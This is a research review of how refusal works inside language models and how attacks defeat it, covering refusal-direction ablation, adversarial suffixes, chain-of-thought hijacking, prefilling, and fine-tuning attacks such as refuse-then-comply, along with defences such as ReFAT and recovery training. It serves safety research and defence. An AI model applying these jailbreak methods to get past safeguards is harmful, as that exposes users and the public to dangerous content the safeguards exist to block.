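Removing the refusal direction is a very clear example of a derived attack. The team located the direction, built the edit from it, and showed on separate requests that the edit works. The edit has since worked on models outside the original 13, such as Qwen2.5. The 2024 paper did not predict this, since it did not claim that the edit would work on untested models, but the later successes make it unlikely that the original result was due to the choice of models.

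The mechanistic account of refusal seems to have had limited predictive value. Anyone who had followed the fine-tuning work knew in 2023 that the owner of open weights could remove refusal. The mechanistic account added that a single edit would do it with little compute and no harmful answers to train on, and it explained roughly why. It was not a prediction that outsiders would invent abliteration, because the people who practise abliteration took the method from the paper.

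## Prompt attacks that suppress the refusal direction

Most jailbreaks are prompts from people who cannot edit the model's weights. If the refusal direction makes a chat model refuse, a prompt that gets past refusal should reduce the model's activation along that direction, and measuring this activation should help predict which prompts will work. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on adversarial suffixes.

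### One suffix in one small model

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to get the model to answer it. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses white-box access to a model to search for suffixes that make it more likely to begin its answer by complying. Some of these suffixes also work on requests and models not used in the search, including commercial models.

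The refusal direction paper came eleven months later, so its analysis of suffixes is an explanation after the fact. It is still one of the better explanations of that kind, because Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from plain requests before looking at what a suffix did to it. They took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models, and ran 128 harmful requests under three conditions: alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. In each condition, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the answer. The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random strings, so extra text alone makes little difference. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

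They then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer's attention step consists of parallel units called heads, which each weigh the earlier tokens differently. They picked the eight heads that added most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the words of the request, but when the suffix was present, most of their attention moved to the suffix and they added much less along the refusal direction.

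Arditi and colleagues say that their evidence from one model and one suffix is not a full explanation. Their benchmark results also suggest that suffixes do more than suppress the refusal direction. On Llama-2 70B with its default system prompt, GCG suffixes optimised separately for each request succeeded 36.0% of the time, while the weight edit that deletes the refusal direction succeeded 4.4% of the time. A suffix cannot remove more of the direction than the edit does. Separate optimisation gave the suffixes an advantage, but they probably also weakened the system prompt's effect.

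In October 2023, Zou and a partly different team published a conflicting result in their work on representation engineering, a group of methods for reading and steering activations. They extracted a direction for harmfulness and found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge the contrast with their own finding. Both results can be right if the two teams measured different things, and Zou's team did hold that their direction was distinct from refusal. A suffix could then stop a model from refusing while its activations still represent the request as harmful. Zou's team also found that amplifying the harmfulness signal increased refusals even when a jailbreak was present. If the signal does survive, developers could use it to detect suffix attacks that can no longer be detected from the refusal direction.

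### The claim of a shared mechanism

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) made the much broader claim that very different attacks all work by removing the refusal direction. They tested four attacks on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: GCG; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; and a fixed set of human-written templates.

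For each attack, the team averaged the change that successful prompts made to the activations at the end of the request. In all three models, the average change pointed away from refusal far more than chance would explain. Because the average left out failed prompts, this comparison doesn't show whether they moved the activations any less.

Next they put the direction back. While a model processed a successful jailbreak, they overwrote the component of each activation $h$ along the unit refusal direction $\hat r$ with $\bar r$, the mean component for the original harmful requests:

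$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^\top h + \bar r$$

The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply when Yu and colleagues set the refusal direction to the level of a harmful request. They treat this as causal confirmation that the attacks work by suppressing the refusal signal, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so this change might cause a refusal whatever else the jailbreak had done. The experiment shows that a strong refusal signal overrides these attacks, though they might have succeeded for some reason other than a weak signal.

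### Training models to refuse without the direction

Yu and colleagues' defence, ReFAT, provides a better test of whether prompt attacks work by removing the refusal direction. They fine-tuned each model to refuse harmful requests, and on some of those requests they removed the direction from the model's activations. They recomputed the direction every few steps because training changes it. If prompt attacks work by removing the direction, a model that has learned to refuse without it should resist them. This prediction could easily have failed, although it concerned attacks that already existed.

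The table gives ASRs in percent before and after ReFAT, on 400 harmful requests and averaged over three judges.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 27.1 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 → 0.9 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 6.5 |
| Hand-written templates | 7.1 → 5.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 |
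| Removing the direction | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |

Every attack success rate fell, most by more than half. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left GCG's success rate at 28.3% on Llama-3, 57.5% on Mistral and 54.7% on Gemma, so removing the refusal direction during training helped against GCG. It made no difference against the hand-written templates on Gemma, where both kinds of training left the success rate at 9.9%.

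It is less clear how much the account of refusal contributed. Yu and colleagues also tested two defences that use no theory of refusal and instead search for the internal disturbance that most encourages a harmful answer. On Llama-3 these cut GCG's success rate to 9.1% and 11.8%, slightly better than ReFAT. They did much worse than ReFAT when the attack removed the refusal direction, which succeeded 45.0% and 36.5% of the time. Knowing about the direction let ReFAT train with about a tenth as many passes through the model and protected against attacks on the direction itself, but on Llama-3 it gave no extra protection against suffixes.

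The suffixes that still worked after ReFAT often made the model respond in a different language or style. One got the model to write harmful code with an apology in Italian, and another got it to answer in slangy English. Yu and colleagues suspect that they computed the refusal direction from too narrow a set of instructions.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar defence called DeepRefusal. The researchers computed the direction once, before training, and then ablated it at randomly chosen layers and tokens. To prepare the model for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, they also trained it to refuse after a harmful opening. They tested each technique separately on Llama-3 8B. The ASRs, again in percent, include one for an attack that presents the harmful request as a coding task.

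| Training | GCG suffixes | Ablation | Prefilling | Coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.0 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Refusal training only | 62.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 58.8 |
| With harmful openings | 50.0 | 77.7 | 3.0 | 46.7 |
| With ablation | 50.0 | 0.0 | 83.7 | 5.2 |
| With both | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The model trained only under ablation no longer relied on the refusal direction to refuse, since removing it never produced a harmful answer. But GCG suffixes succeeded on half of the requests. If suffixes worked only by removing the direction, this model should have resisted them. Training only on harmful openings also left GCG's success rate at 50%, while combining the two kinds of training cut it to 2%. Suffixes therefore seem to succeed on this model in two ways, by weakening the refusal direction and by forcing a compliant opening, and either can work without the other.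 The GCG tests used at most 100 requests, but the drop from 50% to 2% is far larger than the variation Xie and colleagues saw when they repeated the tests with different random seeds.

On Llama-3, ablation during training accounts for nearly all of DeepRefusal's protection against the coding attack, even though the training included no such prompts. But on Mistral, the attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time against the full defence, compared with 86.5% on the original model. Representation rerouting, which doesn't use the refusal direction, reduced this to 15.4%. On Llama-2, recomputing and removing the refusal direction after DeepRefusal training still worked on 36.9% of requests. The headline claim of a reduction of about 95% does not reflect these failures.

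Xie and colleagues also tried a version that continually recomputes the direction, as ReFAT does. Removing the direction from the resulting Llama-3 produced harmful answers 75.8% of the time, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for ReFAT. It is hard to say which figure better describes the method, because the two teams used different training recipes and judges, and Yu's version of the attack resets the direction to its average level on harmless requests instead of deleting it. With DeepRefusal, Llama-3 also refused 29.0% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

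### Predicting which suffixes will work widely

Suffixes vary in how many requests they get a model to answer, and some work on many, including requests that weren't used to find them. If internal measurements can identify these widely effective suffixes in advance, they have some predictive value even for an old attack.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for one request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it jailbreaks the model. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

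The researchers first looked for the path by which a suffix affects the answer. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed markers between the request and the answer, the jailbreaks nearly always failed. Blocking other paths had much less effect. Blocking the path through the markers still defeated most attacks when the researchers supplied a compliant opening themselves, so the suffix must do more than produce that opening. They also copied the attention output at the markers from a successful attack into a failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

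They then measured how far the suffix dominates what the last marker receives. Let $y$ be the total attention output there, and $y_s$ the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

$$D_s = \frac{\langle y_s, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The token scores add up to 1. If $y = (4, 0)$, with $(3, 1)$ coming from the suffix and $(1, -1)$ from the request, the suffix scores $12/16 = 0.75$ and the request 0.25. In some layers of Gemma 2, a GCG suffix accounted for nearly all the output and the harmful request for almost none. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. The shift in attention that Arditi and colleagues saw with one suffix therefore seems typical of GCG.

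Across 350 suffixes, dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which suggests that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ranking. The correlation persisted when the team measured dominance only on refused attempts, so dominance does not merely reflect whether an attempt succeeded. Measuring it takes one pass through the model, without generating an answer, and works to some extent with a single request. Someone with the model's weights could therefore rank suffixes by dominance before testing them on hundreds of requests.

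The researchers also used this finding to strengthen the attack. Adjusting the search to favour hijacking raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1 8B and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5 1.5B, without extra computation. They also built a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the markers. On a set of prompts that had succeeded about 60% of the time, the defence reduced the success rate to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama-3.1. The suffixes came from ordinary GCG, so these figures don't measure how well the defence works against an adaptive attack.

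Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction itself as a predictor. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models and tried each suffix on the other requests, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. For each pair they computed the suffix's push, the amount by which it lowers the activation's component along the refusal direction $r$:

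$$\text{push} = \langle a, r \rangle - \langle a_s, r \rangle$$

Here $a$ is the activation at the end of the plain request, and $a_s$ is the activation with the suffix added. They also measured how strongly the plain request activates the direction and how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to that direction.

In a regression that included all three quantities, a push against the refusal direction one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9 on Llama 3.2 1B, 21 on Qwen2.5 3B, 31 on Vicuna 13B and 37 on Llama-2 7B. The three quantities and their interactions explained between 19% and 69% of the variation in success. Requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the models. Movement at right angles to the direction raised the odds of success on two models and lowered them on the other two. Similarity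 of meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on any model, so reading the requests would have revealed little about which suffixes transfer.

Prediction from one model to another gave mixed results. For suffixes that Ball and colleagues made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. For suffixes made on Qwen and tried on Llama 3.2, no measurement had a statistically significant effect. Very few of those suffixes worked, which left little to predict, but a cautious developer would most want to forecast attacks from an easier model on a harder one.

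The team also used the measurements to change the attacks, and the effects were small. When they rephrased requests, versions that activated the refusal direction less were easier to break, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. When they altered GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push, the ASR on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six strengths, and the two highest strengths did worse than ordinary GCG. Favouring movement at right angles raised the ASR from 1.5% to 2.7%, a difference of 24 successes in 2,000 attempts. These are derived attacks, like the version that favours hijacking, but they only improve a method that attackers already had.

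This forecasting also covers only one family of attacks. The regressions use past successes and failures, and they help rank new suffixes of the same kind. Neither set of measurements gives reason to expect a different kind of prompt to work.

### Long reasoning and a weaker refusal signal

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that long reasoning about something harmless can make refusal less reliable. Many researchers had expected reasoning to make refusal more reliable, since it gives the model more opportunity to recognize that a request is harmful.

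Earlier work had shown that models follow instructions less well after very long reasoning, so "Chain-of-Thought Hijacking" tested 100 harmful requests on an open model, s1-32B, with three lengths of reasoning. The model complied with 27% of the requests when its reasoning was cut short, 51% at its natural length and 80% when it was encouraged to reason for longer. The paper then introduced a black-box attack that makes a model work through a lengthy harmless problem before it deals with the harmful request. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack's success rate was 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The best earlier attack tested reached 69%, 65%, 66% and 22% on the same models. An attacker model revises the prompt after seeing each response, so these are not single-attempt rates.

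The internal explanation came after the attack. Zhao and colleagues computed a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, and removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. As they increased the amount of harmless reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the component along this direction shrank for harmful requests and barely changed for harmless ones. In a separate measurement up to 4,000 tokens, attention to the harmful words also fell relative to attention to the puzzle. They call this effect refusal dilution.

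To test for a cause, Zhao and colleagues identified 60 attention heads that attended less to the harmful words as the reasoning grew longer. Disabling six of them weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did. This links the heads to the signal, but the test did not measure whether the model complied more often. Outsiders also cannot check whether the same thing happens in the commercial models. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 72%, 76% and 68% of 50 requests at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, so its success rate did not rise steadily with effort. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting may not control the length of the reasoning directly.

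Dilution looks much like what Arditi and colleagues saw with a suffix, since harmless text draws attention away from the request and the refusal direction weakens. Someone could have inferred from the 2024 result that any text that draws enough attention away from the request might do this. But Zhao and colleagues found the attack through studies of behaviour and used the refusal direction to explain it afterwards.

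Reasoning can also make refusal harder to suppress. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that removing the refusal direction from four open reasoning models increased harmful compliance less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and noticeably damaged the reasoning models' other abilities. Fixing a particular chain of thought made the model's decision to refuse or comply vary much less. In models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused.

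Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured this protection in a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Steering the model's activations reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, 94% of refusals turned into compliance, and the new text kept 48% of that effect after the steering stopped. These results probably differ from Zhao's because a chain of thought about the harmful request can restate the reasons for refusing, while a long puzzle contains no such reasons.

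Part of the decision to refuse now lies in text that the model writes for itself, so an account based only on activations before the answer would leave that part out. Yang and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought may offer attackers another target. H-CoT, a jailbreak that exploits the safety reasoning in a model's chain of thought, appeared in February 2025, before research on model internals pointed to this target. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 60% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

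## Token depth and prefilling attacks

Researchers find the refusal direction in activations at the end of the request, before the model has written anything. In June 2024, the same month Arditi and colleagues published their account of this direction, Qi, Panda and colleagues concluded in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, an attacker who gets past those tokens has little left to overcome. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the answer and the model continues from there.

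### What refusal training changes in an answer

The team compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful requests from a test set called HEx-PHI and used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. They then ran the chat and base models over these answers and compared their predictions for each next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

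$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to token $k$, and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chat model gives 0.90 and 0.10 and the base model gives 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is about 0.002. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

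In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues made the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even the weakest of the five refusal openings they tried cut the rates to 16.4% and 14.1%. Base models are trained on plenty of text in which a refusal continues as a refusal, so a developer can make one look safe just by making it likely to start with a refusal. The chat models do start that way, and the chat version of Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests.

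Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. In preference training, developers score answers the model generates, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings that would earn a low score.

This account is mechanistic only in a loose sense, because it describes the model's output probabilities and does not identify any direction, layer or attention head that produces them. But it does place refusal at certain token positions, and researchers can test that claim by changing those tokens. Computing the divergence requires the full predictions of both the chat model and its base model, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

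### Why a supplied opening works

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose the probability of a harmful answer's first token is 0.001, and the probability of the rest given that token is 0.9. The model then gives this answer 0.09% of the time, and a tester would probably call it safe. An attacker who supplies the first token raises the probability to 0.9. Refusal training that lowers only the first token's probability therefore gives no protection against this attack.

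The low divergence at later tokens does not by itself prove that the second factor is high. If the chat model has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse at each token of a harmful answer, and the base model has a 0.01% chance, the divergence at each token is only about 0.04. Over 300 tokens, however, the chat model would break off about 95% of the time and the base model about 3%. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues had also found that differences between chat and base models fade over the course of answers unrelated to safety, so refusal training may not be the only reason for the pattern.

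Supplying the opening of an answer and letting the model continue is a better test. When Qi and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama-2 the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. The rate was 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. It is unclear whether the rate levelled off because the model still had some resistance. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. By that standard, even the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the requests when no opening was supplied.

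### The attacks came first

People were already using prefilling attacks when this account appeared. Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine recount in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026). Vega and colleagues called the technique a priming attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used prefilling in an April 2024 paper, and Haize Labs published a prefilling jailbreak for Llama 3 the same year. Qi and colleagues describe both 2024 efforts as concurrent with their own work.

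The other attacks they discuss also predate their account. GCG suffixes, which attackers optimise to produce a compliant opening, date from July 2023. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues obtained harmful answers by sampling repeatedly with different randomness settings, which sometimes produces an opening that is not a refusal. The same month, Xiangyu Qi and some different co-authors showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undoes refusal training. The 2024 paper found that, in Llama-2, this fine-tuning changed the predictions for the first tokens most. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

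Other researchers had also noticed that early tokens matter. Between late 2023 and early 2024, Lin and colleagues, and separately Zhang and Wu, reported that fine-tuning mostly affects the beginning of a text. In January 2024, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues reported a similar effect and used it to design a jailbreak, so their attack counts as derived. A month later, Xu and colleagues published a defence that makes safety disclaimers more probable at the start of an answer.

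Shallow safety alignment is therefore an after-the-fact explanation of prefilling, suffixes, repeated sampling and harmful fine-tuning. It's a fairly good one, because it gives a single reason for four attacks that look unrelated, and its central measurement compares chat models with base models and doesn't depend on any jailbreak. Qi and colleagues also claimed more generally that such alignment fails "if anything triggers a non-refusal prefix". That claim covers attacks nobody had tried, but it doesn't specify which inputs would trigger such a prefix.

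### Training a model to recover

If shallow training is the cause, deeper training should make all these attacks less effective. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama-2 7B on "safety recovery examples", in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Neither human writers nor the model itself would normally produce such text, because it is incoherent. For the 256 harmful requests they used, the refusal came at the start half the time, as usual, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour.

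The table shows the ASRs in percent before and after this training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are other sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffixes, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffixes, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
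| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The training examples closely resemble a prefilling attack, so the improvement in the first two rows is not surprising. The results for suffixes and sampling are stronger evidence, since the training included neither. But GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests, so either suffixes do something besides forcing a compliant opening or recovery training did not go far enough. Xie and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3 support the first explanation, since suffixes continued to work well until training also removed the refusal direction.

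The model's divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, as intended, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training.

### Protecting the first tokens

For fine-tuning attacks, Qi and colleagues proposed a constraint on the training itself. It is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the company controls the training procedure but the customer supplies the data. The constraint gives each token in the training data a weight that determines how strongly it can change the model:

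$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ lies between 0 and 1, $\pi_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. At the start, the two models agree, so $\Delta_t = 0$ and the weight is 1. If training makes a token ten times as probable as it was originally, the weight falls to about 0.02 at positions two to five, where the team set $\beta_t = 2$, so further training on that token has little effect. After position five, where $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is still about 0.89.

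After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate on Llama-2 was 88.9% without the constraint and 4.6% with it. The constraint also reduced the rate from 79.5% to 8.1% for an attack that teaches the model to regard itself as an absolutely obedient agent, and from 90.9% to 10.9% for one that makes it comply only when a secret trigger is present. Results on Gemma were similar. The constraint had little effect on benign fine-tuning, although Llama-2's accuracy after training on school mathematics was 37.4% with it, compared with 41.7% without it.

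These were good results against known attacks, but *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), published the previous month, had already given a reason for caution. Researchers made models that had undergone two kinds of fine-tuning attack begin with a genuine refusal. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the normalised rate of unsafe answers stayed at around 50%, so a model may open safely and still go on to give a harmful answer.

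Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, built an attack on this possibility. They fine-tuned models on harmless requests to which the answer first refuses on safety grounds and then helps anyway. The model learns that a refusal is no reason to stop. They explain the idea by splitting the probability of a harmful answer $H$ according to whether the answer opens with a refusal $R$:

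$$P(H) = P(H \mid R)\,P(R) + P(H \mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R)$$

Earlier attacks that use only harmless data make refusal openings rarer, while the new attack leaves them common and raises $P(H \mid R)$. The team measured each part separately on Llama-3 8B, with these results in percent:

| Fine-tuning | Harmful overall | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful after another opening |
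|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 90.7 | 3.7 | 87.0 |
| Always agree first | 56 | 13 | 3 | 86.3 |
| Refuse, then comply | 56 | 85.7 | 65 | 87.3 |
| Openly harmful data | 96 | 3.7 | 78 | 97.3 |

For the new attack, the formula gives about 68% instead of the measured 56%, probably because the team measured the last two columns with openings they supplied themselves. The difference between the two harmless-data attacks is still clear.

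Kazdan and colleagues then forced every answer to a harmful request to begin with a refusal. On Llama-3, this reduced the agree-first attack's success rate from 56% to 3%, but the refuse-then-comply attack's success rate rose from 56% to 65%. The refuse-then-comply attack also worked through commercial fine-tuning services. With 1,000 training examples, it raised the attack success rate from 8.6% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI paid the team a bug bounty.

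Kazdan and colleagues' results partly conflict with those of the earlier paper "No Two Devils Alike". They found that a forced refusal reduced the obedient-agent attack's success on Llama-3 from 73% to 5%, while "No Two Devils Alike" found that much of the danger from the same attack remained even after long refusals. The two papers measured harm differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. In both papers, some fine-tuning attacks affected more than the opening of the response.

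Kazdan and colleagues cite the finding that safety is only a few tokens deep and target what this leaves exposed, so theirs counts as a derived attack, not one that Qi and colleagues' paper predicted. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) describes a later attack that defeated a first-token constraint of the kind Qi and colleagues had proposed, and reports an attack success rate of 92.11% on Llama-2 7B with the constraint active. The attacker first trains the model to refuse harmless questions until it refuses indiscriminately, then trains it on a few ordinary helpful answers. The constraint barely restricts this second step because the answers match what the original model would have said, but in learning to answer again, the model also stops refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues had argued that constraining the first tokens should protect a model during fine-tuning. That prediction failed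 here, though they had warned that adaptive attacks might defeat their methods.

### Prefilling current models

Prefilling still works on open-weight models. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 of them from six developers, including recent reasoning models, on 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 types of prefill, with five versions of each. An answer counted as harmful only if two judges rated it highly useful to someone seeking to cause harm. When one harmful answer in the 115 attempts at a request counted as a success, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every recent model and reached 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

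Repeated attempts raise those scores, so the team also sent each plain request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefilling could add little on that measure. Prefilling made a large difference for models that mostly refused the plain requests, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking. The most effective type of prefill against that model succeeded more than 90% of the time with five attempts.

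The success of a prefill depended on its wording. On average across six model set-ups, a general promise to help that didn't mention the topic succeeded only 19.6% of the time, compared with 47.1% for a promise that named the harmful request and 73.7% for text imitating an internal system message. If refusal depended only on the first few tokens, as in the simplest version of the shallow account, a general promise should have been enough. Current models seem able to refuse even after a general promise, and the stronger prefills probably work by changing how the model interprets the whole situation.

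Someone who had read the 2023 work on priming attacks could have predicted, without any theory of token depth, that prefilling would keep working. The theory gave a reason to expect it to work on models trained in the same way, and suggested recovery training as a remedy. Developers don't seem to have solved the problem for open-weight models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that prefilling also gets past TAR and SEAM, two defences designed to stop people from fine-tuning away a model's refusals. In a few settings, removing the refusal direction as well made the attack stronger.

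A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to accept prefills. Anthropic once recommended prefilling for controlling the format of answers and keeping Claude in character, in *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide that Qi and colleagues cite. In a later version of the guide, Anthropic excluded prefilling from extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a note from the software company Agno to its customers. A developer posted an error message to the same effect in June 2026, in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*.

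Other companies still offer prefilling. DeepSeek explains how to supply the start of an answer in *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, and its *Chat Completions API* also lets developers supply the model's reasoning. Huawei Cloud documented prefilling for DeepSeek-V3.2 in August 2026, and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists Mistral among the providers that support it. Withdrawing the feature protects only models whose weights remain private, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can still prefill its answers.

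### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model's first tokens after the request belong to its chain of thought rather than its answer, and an attacker can prefill either. Struppek and colleagues found that when they prefilled the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1, the models often produced harmful content there and then refused in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes, since the attacker can read the reasoning. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, prefilling the reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with all 115 attempts, but skipping the reasoning and prefilling the answer succeeded on at least 99%. Most of this model's resistance to prefilling therefore seems to come from its reasoning. Skipping the reasoning also reduced accuracy on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points for nearly all types of prefill, though this may not matter to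 an attacker who only wants facts.

Some reasoning models lose their tendency to refuse just before they begin the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, the estimate stayed about as high as in safer models through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3-thinking, which do better on safety tests, showed little or no such drop. The paper explains a weakness that was already known, and it locates the failure at a position that a study of only the answer's first tokens would miss.

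The first token of a model's reasoning is a much weaker sign of whether it will refuse than the first token of an ordinary chat model's answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked how likely reasoning models were, at each layer, to begin with a refusal word or with an affirmative one such as "Okay". In the later layers, affirmative words rose towards the top of the predictions whether or not the model eventually gave a harmful answer. So a compliant-looking start is normal in these models and doesn't mean that refusal has failed. To find where in the reasoning refusal becomes more or less likely, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model regenerate the rest ten times.

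### Forced answer letters

A user can also control the opening of the response without writing it, by asking for an answer in a fixed format. If the model must reply with A, B, C or D, it cannot begin with an apology. Chen and colleagues showed in 2026 that turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions gets past refusal in 14 models, but they did not examine the models' internals.

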